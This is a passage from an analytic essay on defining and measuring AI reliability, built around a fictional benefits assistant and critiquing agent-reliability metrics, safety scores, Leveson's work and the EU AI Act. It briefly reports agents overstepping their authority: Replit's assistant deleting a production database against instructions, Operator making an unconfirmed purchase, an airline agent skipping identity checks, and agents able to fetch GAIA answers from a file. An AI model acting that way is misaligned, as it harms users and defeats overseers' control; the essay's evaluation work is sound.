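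The third assistant is never right but still gets a full score, which is correct for a metric that measures only repetition. The dashboard has a real example. Princeton University's *Claude 3 Haiku* gives that model, the oldest in the study, an accuracy of 20.5% on τ-bench and an outcome consistency of 0.761. Princeton University's *GPT-5.2* gives the newer model an accuracy of 60.3% and an outcome consistency of 0.795. These figures fit three runs of each of the 26 tasks, not the five runs in the paper, since 20.5% is 16 successes out of 78. If there were three runs, Claude 3 Haiku failed at least 16 tasks every time, and those repeated failures account for most of its consistency.

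The measured score tends to be higher when there are fewer runs. An assistant that is right 90% of the time on every question would score about 0.76 on average over three runs and 0.71 over five, and this average approaches 0.64 as the number of runs grows. For *K* runs, the average score is (2*p* − 1)² + 4*p*(1 − *p*)/*K*. To compare two suppliers by this metric, the benefits office would have to specify the number of runs.

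Earlier versions of the paper used a formula for outcome consistency that overstated the variation between runs, so any task with mixed results scored 0. Four readers reported the mistake, and the conference version corrects it. The corrected formula gives 0.36 to an agent that succeeds four times out of five and 0.04 to one that succeeds three times. Consistency figures from the 14-model draft that the team announced in the blog post *New Paper* predate the correction. They make agents look less consistent than the corrected figures do, because the old formula could only lower a score.

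Even the corrected metric counts only successes and failures and doesn't compare the answers. Suppose the assistant wrongly refuses a claimant twice, saying on Monday that she earns too much and on Thursday that she has too much in savings. It failed both times, so it scores 1, but the claimant has received two different explanations. An office that wants the same answer every time has to compare the answers.

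### What the tests found

Rabanser and colleagues' main finding is that over two years of releases, models became much more accurate but only slightly more reliable. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, where, according to Princeton University, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors.

Agents that could do a task often failed to do it every time. They chose similar types of action from run to run but in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit even when the result is right. Cost and effort also varied widely, especially on GAIA. The researchers set the models' temperature, which controls random variation in their output, to zero wherever they could. The remaining differences came from sources such as rounding in parallel calculations and the load on the provider's servers. Reasoning models don't offer that setting,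 so they ran with the provider's defaults. The "same conditions" in a definition of consistency can therefore include things that neither the office nor the claimant controls.

Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a problem and so vary more between runs. Some of the difference may instead come from small models failing the same tasks every time, which is how the researchers explain high consistency on hard questions.

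The formula may also account for part of the slow progress. If an agent's success rate on every task rose from 10% to 50%, its outcome consistency would fall from 0.64 to 0, and it would return to 0.64 only at a success rate of 90%. Outcome consistency on the dashboard shows a similar dip, from 0.80 for the agent with 16.7% accuracy to 0.55 for one with 50.3%, then up to 0.87 for one with 79.0%. So this metric isn't fully independent of accuracy in practice, although the metrics are supposed to be. The overall score also leaves little room for improvement, because the agent with 16.7% accuracy already has 0.69 and the best agent has 0.87.

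In the robustness tests, most agents coped well with technical faults and reformatted data. They were less robust to paraphrased instructions, and several did much worse on GAIA when only the wording had changed. Rabanser and colleagues think paraphrasing does less harm on τ-bench because only a few actions are possible, while on GAIA a slightly different reading can lead an agent into an entirely different search. The benefits assistant would face both situations, since it has little room to misread when filling in a form but much more when a claimant describes her working life in her own words.

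The good results on faults are less reassuring than they look. The researchers triggered a fault in 20% of tool calls, but in their published code, the testing software then retries the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and then 70% chance of recovery. If the experiments ran this way, a lasting fault reached the agent in only about 2% of calls (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3). The metric also divides accuracy under stress by normal accuracy, so an agent that fails most tasks under normal conditions can still score well. Claude 3 Haiku scored a perfect 1 on τ-bench for both faults and paraphrases while failing about four tasks in five.

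A paraphrase test is fair only if the paraphrases mean the same as the original. In one example, which uses stronger paraphrasing than the main results, a traveller's "3 checked bags" becomes a few bags "with me", three in total. The new wording could mean carry-on bags, so an agent that books the two requests differently may have understood both correctly.

The results on predictability were mixed. Calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual success, has improved noticeably, especially in Claude models. Discrimination, whether an agent is more confident about the tasks it gets right, has generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models got worse. Even on τ-bench, most models' confidence was no better than chance at telling their successes from their failures. The most accurate agent on the dashboard, at 80.0%, has a discrimination score of 0.54,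 compared with 0.5 for guessing.

For the benefits office, discrimination is more useful than calibration. Suppose the assistant decides 1,000 claims a month, gets 80 wrong, and passes the 100 with the lowest confidence to caseworkers. If it reports 92% confidence for every claim, it is perfectly calibrated, but the 100 claims are in effect a random sample and contain about 8 of the errors. If its confidence were always lower for wrong decisions than for right ones, the caseworkers would see all 80 errors.

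### Limits and criticism

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do. They also ran each benchmark with a single scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools), and another could produce a different profile. Setting the temperature to zero may have made the agents look more consistent than they would be in use. The choice of metrics is also partly subjective.

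Flaws in the benchmarks also affected the results. While preparing the final version, the team found that agents could get GAIA's answers from a file on the test system or from websites hosting copies, and blocked both. On τ-bench, restricting the test to the 26 verified tasks improved almost every agent's predictability, because an agent that is confidently right looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong. Consistency showed no such general improvement, as testing theory would predict, since an agent can behave consistently whether or not the answer key is right.

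A review of the 14-model draft on PREreview, a site for open reviews of research papers, recommends acceptance but raises objections. The overall score weights its parts equally, although a bank and a research assistant would care about different failures, and the paper offers little guidance on choosing other weights. If consistent models also tend to be well calibrated, the score counts one strength twice, so the reviewer asks for an analysis of how the metrics correlate. The reviewer also distrusts models' self-reported confidence because it can change with the wording of the question. Rabanser and colleagues reply in the paper that ordinary users of commercial models can't see the internal probabilities and that better methods cost more, so self-reports are what most buyers will have. This reply justifies testing self-reports but doesn't show that they are good evidence.

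Rabanser and colleagues are also optimistic about what consistency tests would have prevented. They suggest that a test of outcome consistency would have revealed that New York City's chatbot, which gave businesses illegal advice, answered the same question differently. They suggest this in hindsight and don't report such a test. A chatbot that gave everyone the same illegal advice would still have scored 1 for outcome consistency.

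Rabanser and colleagues argue for measuring reliability separately from accuracy because two agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways, like the first two assistants in the table above. To the objection that a sufficiently capable agent would be reliable anyway, they agree that an agent with perfect accuracy would also be perfectly consistent, but point out that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks.

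### When consistency is unwelcome

People sometimes want varied results. If the benefits office used an AI system to suggest slogans for a leaflet, a system that produced the same five every time would be consistent but not much help. Rabanser and colleagues discuss this objection, using brainstorming tools as an example. They reply that whether a dimension is desirable depends on the application, so users of the framework may weight it differently, leave it out, or use it as a diagnostic without aiming for a high score. They add that varying its sequence of actions can help an agent get round unexpected obstacles, and that training for consistency may discourage a model from exploring new strategies.

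This reply is sensible for people choosing metrics, but it makes it hard to define "reliable" as "consistent" in a general principle. If users may drop consistency whenever it doesn't suit the task, "reliable" can't mean "consistent" for every AI system. The leaflet tool could still be reliable in another sense, for example by never suggesting a slogan that misstates the benefit rules.

Pan and colleagues offer a narrower condition that avoids some of the problem. They require of reliable reasoning, among other things, that independent repetitions not contradict one another when the system claims certainty. A tool that offers ten slogans as suggestions claims no certainty about any of them, so its output may vary freely. The benefits assistant does claim certainty when it tells someone she doesn't qualify, so giving the opposite answer to the same facts on another day would break the condition.

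Even there, only the decision, the amount and the rule that the assistant relies on should have to be the same each time. The explanation may differ, and probably should if one claimant reads easily and another doesn't. A consistency clause should therefore list the parts of the output that have to match. The office can then run each test claim several times, compare only those parts, and use the caseworkers' decisions to check whether the repeated answer is right.

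## Reliability as the absence of unintended harm, and choosing among the meanings

Even an assistant that gives the right answer every time can cause harm. Suppose the benefits assistant correctly finds that a claimant doesn't qualify for rent support, then posts the decision to her old address, where a former partner opens it. The decision agrees with the benefit rules, the session didn't crash, and a second run would give the same result, but she has lost her privacy. Under the last of the four readings AI and Faith suggested for the Rome Call's clause, a reliable system causes no unintentional harm, so the assistant was unreliable. Engineers usually call the absence of such harm safety, and many treat it as separate from reliability.

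### Safety and reliability as different properties

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who studies accidents, has made the best-known case for separating reliability from safety. Her book *Engineering a Safer World* has a section called "Confusing Safety with Reliability". The article *Is There a Direct Correlation Between Reliability & Safety?* quotes her conclusion that high reliability is "neither necessary nor sufficient for safety". A system can fail often in ways that hurt nobody, and it can meet its specification and still do harm if the specification is wrong.

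The Mars Polar Lander, one of five losses that Leveson examines in *The Role of Software in Spacecraft Accidents*, is an example of a wrong specification. The lander's software had to shut down the descent engines within 50 milliseconds of touchdown, because a later shutdown could tip it over. A magnetic sensor on each of its three legs detected contact with the ground. Engineers knew that these sensors also give a brief false signal when the legs unfold, but the software requirements didn't mention this, so the programmers didn't allow for it. Nobody knows for certain, but most likely the software treated the false signal as a landing and switched off the engines 40 metres up, and the lander hit the surface at 22 metres per second.

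The case is slightly complicated by another requirement, that the flight software protect against a premature touchdown signal, although the requirement didn't explain where such a signal might come from. The software failed to meet that requirement, but it met the detailed requirements that the programmers had. Avižienis and colleagues define failure by what a system is for, so they would say that it failed. Anyone who calls a system "reliable" therefore has to say which document they are judging it against.

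Leveson found that the requirements were wrong in at least four of the five losses. She had picked accidents that involved software, so they don't show how often requirements are wrong, but they do show that more reliable parts would not have helped. The Ariane 5 rocket's backup guidance computer shut down just as the main one did, because both ran the same software and received the same unexpected number. That software had worked on the slower Ariane 4. Leveson concludes that safe use in one setting provides no information about safety in another. This is too strong if the settings are nearly alike, but a supplier whose assistant has served another region without trouble should have to show that the two regions are nearly alike.

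Rabanser and colleagues imagine two file-management agents that each get 80% of their tasks right. One sometimes misnames a folder, which takes a few seconds to correct. The other has twice permanently deleted documents from a shared drive and once overwrote a configuration file that took engineers hours to rebuild. Few people would want the second agent, and even a less accurate one could be a better choice if all its failures were harmless.

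Some sources hold that safety depends at least partly on reliability. Fort Hays State University's *CSCI 441*, course notes based on a standard textbook, defines safety much as Leveson does, as causing no damage whether or not a system meets its specification. But it also calls reliability "essential for safety". Writing in Reliamag, a practitioner with over 30 years in the field agrees with Leveson that a reliable system can be unsafe and an unreliable one safe. He adds that in his experience a reliable operation is safer, partly because it has fewer unexpected stops.

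The disagreement mostly depends on whether a system has a harmless way to stop. A descending lander has none, so its engines must keep working. The benefits assistant usually has one, because it can hand the claim to a caseworker. On the last day before a deadline it doesn't, because an interruption would cost the claimant money. Reliability is therefore necessary for safety at some moments and not at others, even in the same system.

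### What "unintended" leaves out

If unintended harm is damage that neither the maker nor the user of a system meant to cause, the definition leaves out damage that either of them intended. Some of that damage should be left out. For example, when the benefit rules give a claimant nothing, she is worse off than she hoped, but the office meant that result and nobody would call the assistant unreliable because of it.

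Other omissions are harder to defend, because a clause against unintended harm is weakest where somebody wants the harm. A fraudster might use the assistant to redirect a stranger's rent support to his own account. He is a user and he intends the stranger's loss, so the assistant still counts as reliable. The same is true if the office, to save money, asks for a form so long that a tenth of claimants give up, because it intends their loss too.

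The word "unintended" is also ambiguous when side effects are foreseeable. Suppose the supplier decides to confirm claimants' identity by text message, knowing and regretting that some of them have no mobile phone and will lose benefits. The clause covers these losses if "unintended" means that nobody was aiming at the result. If it means "unforeseen", as it often does in the phrase "unintended consequences", the clause doesn't cover them, and the supplier could avoid a breach by listing the problem in its manual. The first reading is better because the second rewards a supplier for identifying a risk and then ignoring it.

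Safety engineers avoid the problem by not asking about intentions. According to NASA's *Introduction to System Safety* (2013), the goal of system safety is to prevent foreseeable accidents and to minimise the effects of unforeseen ones. The benefits office could list the foreseeable losses that the assistant must prevent. For the rest, it could require that a caseworker be able to reverse any of the assistant's filings within 30 days. NASA counts destroyed property, environmental harm and a failed mission as losses, as well as death and injury. The office would list lost money, missed deadlines and exposed files, and would have to decide whether to include three months of worry about a wrong refusal.

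Authorisation is easier to check than intention, because people can write it down in advance. Rabanser and colleagues mention two incidents in which an agent acted without authorisation. Replit's coding assistant deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it, and OpenAI's agent Operator bought something without asking for the required confirmation. In either case, an investigator can compare what the agent did with what it had permission to do, without finding out what anyone intended.

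Pan and colleagues define failure to include unauthorised actions, privacy breaches and unsafe use of tools, even if the final output is correct. They also distinguish whether an agent carried out its own checks and stopping rules from whether its actions stayed within its authority. They recommend specifying an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's, including permitted tools, prohibited actions, conditions for stopping, and actions that need a person's confirmation. Technical controls that the agent can't override should enforce these limits.

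For the benefits assistant, one such limit might be that it must not file anything that would end an existing payment until a caseworker has confirmed the filing. Leveson notes that most safety requirements are best written as statements of what a program must not do, but that software specifications rarely include such statements and industry standards often forbid them. A drafter who has learned to write only positive requirements will probably miss these limits.

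Limits on authority don't replace a list of harms. Rabanser and colleagues describe an airline agent that skips an identity check because the caller has volunteered a booking reference. The caller is the account holder, so no harm results, but the agent has broken a rule, and someone who guessed a reference could exploit the same shortcut. An authorised action can still cause harm. For example, a claimant may confirm a form she doesn't understand and give up a payment she needs.

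### A score for violations and their severity

Rabanser and colleagues measure safety by combining how often an agent violates a constraint with how serious the violations are:

safety = 1 − P(violation) × E[severity | violation]

P(violation) is the share of tasks with at least one violation. The other factor is the average severity among those tasks, with weights of 0.25 for low, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. If a task has several violations, only the most severe counts. The formula follows a classical definition of risk as probability times consequence.

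Suppose the office reviews 1,000 claims and finds violations in 60 of them:

| Severity | Weight | Illustration | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.25 | A letter gives the wrong telephone number | 40 |
| Medium | 0.5 | A payment goes out in the wrong amount | 15 |
| High | 1 | Rent support stops for someone who is entitled to it | 5 |

The probability of a violation is 0.06. The average severity is (40 × 0.25 + 15 × 0.5 + 5 × 1) / 60, or 0.375. The safety score is therefore 1 − 0.06 × 0.375, or about 0.98.

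In the study, a language model, GPT-4o, judged the records of each agent's actions. For customer service, the constraints included making no unauthorised changes, getting amounts right, verifying identity and resisting pressure to bend the rules. The judge also graded errors from 0 to 10, and the researchers converted the grades into the three levels. The conversion is more lenient than the judge's instructions, which class grades from 6 to 8 as "high" and give exposure of personal data as an example. The conversion treats everything up to 8 as medium or lower, so an agent that exposes personal data can receive a weight of only 0.5.

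The choice of constraints matters even more. None of the customer-service constraints that the paper prints forbids wrongly refusing a request. This makes some sense for an airline, whose costliest mistakes are often improper refunds and cancellations. In a benefits office, wrongful refusal may be the most serious harm the assistant can do, yet an assistant that refused everyone could get a perfect score under the airline's constraints.

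Among the 15 agents on Princeton University's dashboard, safety scores range from 0.77 to 1.00, and the share of tasks without a violation ranges from 67% to 99%. The least accurate agent has the lowest safety score, and the most accurate has the highest. Rabanser and colleagues report that recent models violate constraints much less often than older ones. In customer service, the most common violation is a wrong charge or refund, which is relevant to a benefits office because its assistant also handles amounts of money.

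Rabanser and colleagues also say that most violations were of low to moderate severity. But in Princeton University's *Safety on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, which gives customer-service results for 13 agents, every agent's violations had an average weight of at least 0.5, the weight of a medium violation. Both statements can be true if a minority of severe violations raises the average. To find out, a buyer needs the number of violations at each level as well as the score.

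These results also depend on the judge, GPT-4o, which is older than most of the models it assessed. The researchers acknowledge that using a language model as judge introduces its own reliability problems. Almost every agent's safety score improved when the researchers removed the customer-service tasks with known errors, so some of the violations in the full set may have come from faulty tasks rather than from the agents.

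### Why an average hides rare disasters

A more basic problem is that the formula allows many small harms to balance a few grave ones. An assistant that commits the gravest kind of violation in 1% of cases scores 1 − 0.01 × 1, or 0.99. One that commits the mildest kind in 4% of cases scores 1 − 0.04 × 0.25, which is also 0.99. The office could not use these scores to choose between the two assistants, even though over 1,000 claims the first would wrongly end rent support for ten people and the second would send forty people a letter with the wrong telephone number.

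This happens in the published results too. The agent in third place on Princeton University's customer-service page has a safety score of 0.98, but its violations have an average weight of 0.75, the worst of all 13 agents. It ranks high because it violated a constraint in only 3% of tasks. If it attempted each of the 26 tasks five times, that is about four violations, too few to judge their severity with confidence. Readers can't tell from the score of 0.98 how severe the violations were, or how little evidence there is about their severity.

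Different weights would help with this example. If a wrong telephone number had a weight of 0.001, the assistant with 4% mild violations would score 0.99996 and the other would still score 0.99. But somebody has to decide how many wrong telephone numbers are as bad as one lost home. Under the published weights, four are. The scale also stops at 1, so a month without rent support and an eviction may count equally. And because the formula counts tasks, deleting the records of every claimant in the region in a single task counts as one violation.

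Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1% would look good in an average. They instead treat safety as a hard constraint that good results elsewhere can't offset. Princeton University's page on Claude 3 Haiku reports that the model violated a constraint in 64% of customer service tasks, with an average weight of 0.7, which gives a safety score of 0.55. Its overall reliability score, without safety, is 0.70. Including safety as a fourth equal part would lower that only to 0.66, so the average would reveal little about the violations.

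Their argument also counts against their own safety score, which is an average over tasks. Reporting safety separately prevents high consistency or robustness scores from offsetting a disaster, but the 99% of tasks that go well can still offset it within the safety average. It would be better to set a separate limit for each level of severity, as engineers in several industries do.

IEC 61508, the functional safety standard, works roughly in this way. Analysts identify a dangerous event, estimate how often it would happen without protection and how bad it would be, and decide what rate they can tolerate. The protection then has to make up the difference, which determines which of four safety integrity levels (SILs) it needs. For protection that rarely has to act, such as a valve that shuts off gas in an emergency, the levels allow these probabilities of dangerous failure each time someone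 needs it:

| Level | Dangerous failures allowed |
|---|---|
| SIL 1 | Fewer than 1 in 10 |
| SIL 2 | Fewer than 1 in 100 |
| SIL 3 | Fewer than 1 in 1,000 |
| SIL 4 | Fewer than 1 in 10,000 |

Only dangerous failures count toward the allowance, so the valve closing when there is no leak doesn't count, even though it stops production. The standard therefore uses Leveson's distinction between failing and doing harm. Rabanser and colleagues describe a similar scale in aviation, with categories from minor to catastrophic and a target of less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

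The benefits office can't simply claim a SIL for its assistant. A SIL's failure probabilities suit hardware, which wears out at random, and for software the standard mostly prescribes how to develop and check it. But the office can borrow the idea of setting stricter limits for worse failures. It might allow mild violations in 5 of every 100 claims, medium ones in 5 of every 1,000 and grave ones in 1 of every 10,000. Of the two assistants that tied at 0.99, the one with 4% mild violations then passes, while the one with 1% grave violations exceeds its limit a hundredfold. Checking the strictest limit also takes far more test claims. The office still has to decide which harms are grave, but claimants can read and object to that decision more easily than to a weight inside a formula.

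### Choosing a meaning

Each of the four versions of the fictional assistant below meets one meaning of "reliable" and fails another. The last column gives the kind of risk for which a drafter should choose the meaning that version meets.

| Version of the assistant | Meets | Fails | Choose the meaning it meets when the main risk is that… |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the benefit rules exactly and files every decision at once, even if filing ends another payment | Correct performance | Absence of unintended harm | people act on an answer they can't check |
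| Finishes every session, but guesses a claimant's earnings if the database doesn't respond | Crash-freedom | Correct performance | an interruption costs people their work or a deadline |
| Responds to the same facts in the same way, which includes crashing at the same question for everyone with two employers | Consistency | Crash-freedom | people in the same position get different treatment |
| Files nothing until a caseworker has checked it, but drafts different decisions from the same facts | Absence of unintended harm | Consistency | an action is hard to undo or hurts someone who isn't using the system |

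Consistency is most useful where nobody can say what the right answer is. If the office used AI to rank requests for a small hardship fund, it might have no agreed ranking to test against, because experienced caseworkers might reasonably disagree about the order. The office could still require the AI to rank the same requests in the same order on Monday and Thursday. For ordinary benefit claims, which have written rules, correct performance is a better choice.

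Correct performance also covers much of what the other meanings require. If it is measured over all claims started, a crash counts as a failure, and an assistant that was always right would also be consistent. But it largely leaves out unintended harm, because the specification may be wrong, as it was for the lander, or may not mention the people who get hurt. An assistant that only tells claimants whether they qualify could therefore have correct performance as its only reliability requirement, while one that also files forms needs limits on harm too.

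Rabanser and colleagues similarly argue that requirements should rise with an agent's autonomy. A person who reviews everything before it takes effect can catch many of the failures. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful with that review but unacceptable on its own. The office would have to make sure that caseworkers actually check the drafts, which they can't do if they approve 200 an hour.

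A drafter should also require more than one meaning of reliability if the easiest way to meet one requirement is to make the system worse in another respect. An assistant can avoid nearly all the harm it might do by passing every claim to a caseworker, so a drafter who limits harm should also require the assistant to decide a certain share of claims correctly. The assistant can avoid crashes by guessing, so a requirement that it not crash should be paired with one for correct answers. A consistency requirement needs the same addition, because an assistant can be perfectly consistent by refusing everyone.

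Each requirement then needs its own name, because requirements can conflict. When the earnings database fails, correct performance is a reason for the assistant to stop, while crash-freedom is a reason to continue. Naming them separately, instead of calling both "reliability", lets the office write that correct performance takes priority except on the day of a deadline, when the assistant should file the claim and mark the earnings as unconfirmed.

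A shared name also makes figures hard to compare. ISO/IEC 25010 includes availability in reliability. Rabanser and colleagues exclude it because it depends on the servers and not on how the agent behaves, and they also leave safety out of their overall score. An agent could therefore score 0.85 for reliability on their measure while being unavailable every afternoon and sending people's files to strangers. A supplier could truthfully quote this score in a tender, and a competitor could truthfully quote 99.9% uptime under the same heading.

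If the office wants to keep "reliability" as a heading, it can define the term as meeting every requirement listed under that heading, each with its own name and limit. An assistant that fails any one requirement is then unreliable, however well it does on the others.

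## Fixing the function, the conditions, the threshold and the evidence

For every limit the benefits office puts under the heading "reliability", it has to decide what the assistant is for, which benefit claims count, how often the assistant may fail, and how anyone would check. Pan and colleagues ask nearly the same of engineers, arguing that a reliability claim is valid only with a clear definition of failure, a stated operating envelope and documented evidence. They don't list the acceptable failure rate separately, but it needs its own decision because the same assistant can be reliable under one acceptable rate and unreliable under another.

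### Writing down what the system is for

"Works as intended" becomes a usable definition once somebody writes the intention down and readers can tell whose it is. Article 3(12) of the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, does both. The text on the European Commission's *Article 3* page defines a system's "intended purpose" as the use that "is intended by the provider", including the context and conditions of that use. The provider is, roughly, the company that puts the system on the market under its own name. Its intention is what it specifies in the instructions for use, the sales materials and statements, and the technical documentation.

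The definition repeats the word "intended", so it fails the substitution test. The repetition is harmless because the rest of the definition refers to documents that someone can read. Other definitions in the Act build on this one. A system's performance is its ability to achieve its intended purpose. "Reasonably foreseeable misuse" is use outside that purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other AI systems. The partial questions that claimants' own AI agents might send the assistant would probably count as such misuse.

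The mention of sales materials means that if the supplier's brochure promises help "for every kind of household", the supplier can't easily argue, after a year of miscounted earnings, that casual workers fell outside the purpose. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), providers should also describe a system's functions and intended use without ambiguity. If their materials present the system as broadly applicable and don't consistently exclude high-risk uses, its purpose will include those uses. Ruling them out in the terms of service is not enough if the examples or the marketing promote them.

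The European Commission published this draft in May 2026, and it is not binding. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the Commission had not adopted a final version by 20 November. The guidelines also mainly concern whether a system counts as high-risk, not whether it works well. A benefits office in the EU would have little doubt that a system for deciding who is eligible for public benefits is high-risk, because the Act lists that use. The duties for such systems apply from December 2027.

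Article 3(12) lets the provider word the intended purpose, and the provider can choose useless wording. If the documentation gives the purpose as "reliable help with benefits", performance becomes the ability to give reliable help, and the definition is circular again. If it gives the purpose as "general information", a wrong decision on a claim would never count as a failure. The definition also covers only the provider's intention, not that of an office that buys a general chatbot and uses it to decide claims. Under the Act, an office that changes the purpose in this way may take on the provider's obligations.

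The office should therefore write the function into the contract, for example as "When a resident of the region claims rent support, the assistant states whether the claimant qualifies, the monthly amount, and the rule it applied, and it files the form once the claimant has confirmed it." A caseworker can look for each part of that sentence in a finished claim.

### Which cases count

A statement of function doesn't settle how often each kind of claim comes up. Engineers describe this with an operational profile, the range of tasks that a system meets in use and how often each occurs. John Musa of AT&T Bell Laboratories explained how to build one in *Operational Profiles in Software-Reliability Engineering* (1993). A system's overall success rate is then a weighted sum:

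*S* = Σ *w*ᵢ*s*ᵢ

where *w*ᵢ is the share of tasks of kind *i* and *s*ᵢ is the success rate on that kind. In the earlier example, a tenth of claimants have irregular earnings and the assistant gets 20% of their claims right, along with everyone else's, so *S* = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92. In a seaside town where half the claimants do seasonal work, the same software would score 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.60.

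Success rates can vary widely between tasks, as OpenAI's figures for its own coding agents show. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian trade-press report, gives the agents' success rate as 46% on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents succeeded in 79% of cases when monitoring the training of models but in only 25% when writing code for the systems that run the models. OpenAI cautions that its staff may have changed the mix of tasks they give the agents. If monitoring rose from half to four-fifths of a mix of these two tasks, the combined success rate would rise from 52% to 68% with no improvement in the agents.

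Choosing the mix of cases is difficult, and so is deciding what counts as a kind of case. Philosophers call this second difficulty the generality problem. It arises for reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if the process that produced it usually produces true beliefs. In *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism* (1998), Earl Conee and Richard Feldman imagine someone who looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon and comes to believe that there is a maple tree nearby. The process is an instance of seeing, of recognising a tree by its leaves, of judging nearby objects in good light, and of countless other types, each with its own success rate. Reliabilists can't say whether the belief is justified until they pick one of these types, and Conee and Feldman found no principled way to do so.

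A claim for benefits raises the same question. Suppose that all the assistant's wrong decisions come from the error that divides a claimant's earnings by the number of months in which she was paid, and that a particular claimant had work in only one of the past three months. Her claim belongs to all the classes in this table:

| Class of claims | Claims per 1,000 | Share decided correctly |
|---|---|---|
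| All claims | 1,000 | 92% |
| Claims with irregular earnings | 100 | 20% |
| Claims with irregular earnings and at least one month without pay | 80 | 0% |
| Her claim alone | 1 | 0% |

A supplier could quote the first figure and a claimant's lawyer the third, and both would be telling the truth. Feldman pointed out in 1985 that a class is useless if it is very broad or has only one member. A very broad class groups cases that clearly differ, and a class with one member always has a rate of 0% or 100%, which only repeats what happened.

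Some philosophers think the problem is less serious than it looks. Mark Heller, in *The Simple Solution to the Problem of Generality* (1995), argued that when somebody calls a process reliable, the context determines which type they mean. Whether or not this rescues reliabilism, relying on context in a contract is risky because the parties may have different contexts in mind. Unlike philosophers, drafters don't need to discover the right class. They only need to choose one openly and before the results are in, because a supplier that may choose afterwards can search for a class in which its product does well.

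One overall figure would not be enough for the assistant. The office could set a limit for all claims and another for each group it has reason to worry about, such as people who have irregular earnings, work for two employers, or write in a second language. It will miss some groups, but the caseworkers who handle appeals can suggest additions, since they see where mistakes are most common.

### Agents and general-purpose models

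The classical definition of reliability is the probability of working without failure for a stated time under stated conditions. It assumes that someone can supply these details. In an appendix to their study of AI agents, Rabanser and colleagues give three reasons why this is hard for agents built on language models.

Failure is ambiguous, because an agent may reach the right result by an unsafe route, or produce something that looks acceptable but violates an unstated constraint. The operational profile is open-ended, because an agent may encounter web pages, tools and instructions that its designers never listed, so there is no fixed distribution of tasks from which to calculate a failure rate. The operating conditions are also unspecified, since agents vary from run to run and the software, data and users around them keep changing. Putting numbers into the classical formula would therefore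 require assumptions that Rabanser and colleagues think don't hold. They would measure what they can while the theory is developed, and they note that software engineers also counted defects before they built formal models.

Pan and colleagues are more confident in the older methods. They keep the classical definition but reinterpret its terms, so that the function includes tool calls and reasoning as well as the final output, exposure may mean task-hours or tool calls, and retraining a model counts as a repair. The two positions differ less than they seem to, because Rabanser and colleagues doubt that anyone can yet state the function and conditions for agents in general, while Pan and colleagues require a statement for each exact configuration deployed. A benefits office needs only a statement for its own configuration. Its assistant has a short list of tasks, a written body of rules and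 a few tools, so the office can define failure and estimate the profile from last year's claims, although it can't fix in advance how claimants will describe their lives.

A general-purpose model is a harder case because it has no list of tasks. SCAI's *Reliability & Trustworthiness*, a statement of open questions from the Singapore Conference on AI, describes a reliable system as one whose outputs consistently meet "a specific, well-defined set of requirements". It adds that such requirements are particularly difficult to write for generative systems because they can produce so many different outputs. A drafter can still give "reliable" some meaning in three ways.

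The provider can limit its claim to a declared list of uses, such as summarising documents in English. This works only if the provider's advertising keeps to the same list. It also leaves users with no promise about other uses.

A provider and its customers can instead agree on a set of tasks and a score. The provider's promise would then be definite, but it would cover only tasks of that sort. SCAI recommends that the tasks resemble the real work as closely as possible. It also warns that developers may fit their systems to existing tests, so someone has to keep writing new ones.

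The drafter can also state prohibitions that apply to every task. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an agent that should accomplish the user's goal "but never delete files outside the working directory". Checking this doesn't require foreseeing the user's goals, and a small conventional program around the agent could block the deletion. But a model that refuses everything would comply, so the drafter must combine this option with one of the others. An office that bought a general model for its correspondence might declare two uses, test both, and forbid the model to send anything without a caseworker's approval.

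### The threshold is part of the meaning

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reports the length of tasks a model can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. This length depends on how often the model has to succeed. In May 2026, the figures for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview were at least 16 hours at a 50% success rate and about 3 hours at 80%. The model could therefore "reliably" do a day's work if the threshold were 50%, but not if it were 80%.

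Stricter thresholds would shorten the time much further. METR fits a logistic curve to its results, which means that

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b* ln(*h* / *t*)

where *p* is the chance of success on a task of length *t*, *h* is the length at which that chance is 50%, and *b* is the steepness of the curve. With 16 hours at 50% and 3 hours at 80%, *b* is about 0.83. If the curve kept that shape, the length would fall to about 27 minutes at 95% and to less than 4 minutes at 99%. These last two figures are extrapolations, not METR's results, and since 16 hours is a lower bound, the true curve may be flatter and the times shorter still. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, presented METR's newer evaluations of public models. The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

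A 50% threshold is sensible for comparing models, because researchers can estimate the middle of the curve from fewer tasks, but nobody would accept it for a decision on rent. Whether a system counts as reliable depends on the threshold, so a principle that requires systems to be "reliable" without giving one is incomplete, just as "tall" is without a comparison.

One way to choose a number is to base it on the performance of what the system replaces. The British defence training card on measuring reliability, from Military Ethics, requires AI systems that replace people or established methods to perform at least "as reliably as the human or traditional systems they replace". The phrase uses the term it is supposed to explain, but it can still be applied if someone counts human errors in the same way as the system's. If the benefits office had its caseworkers' past decisions rechecked and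 found 4 errors in every 100, the assistant would have to make no more than 4 in every 100.

Even if the assistant matches the caseworkers' average error rate, it may still be a worse choice, because an error in it affects every claimant in the same position until someone fixes it. Caseworkers' errors tend to vary from person to person, so a claimant who gets a wrong answer from one may get the right answer from another. The office also has to weigh wrong refusals against wrong awards, since a rate of 4 in 100 may be too high for wrong refusals but tolerable for wrong awards.

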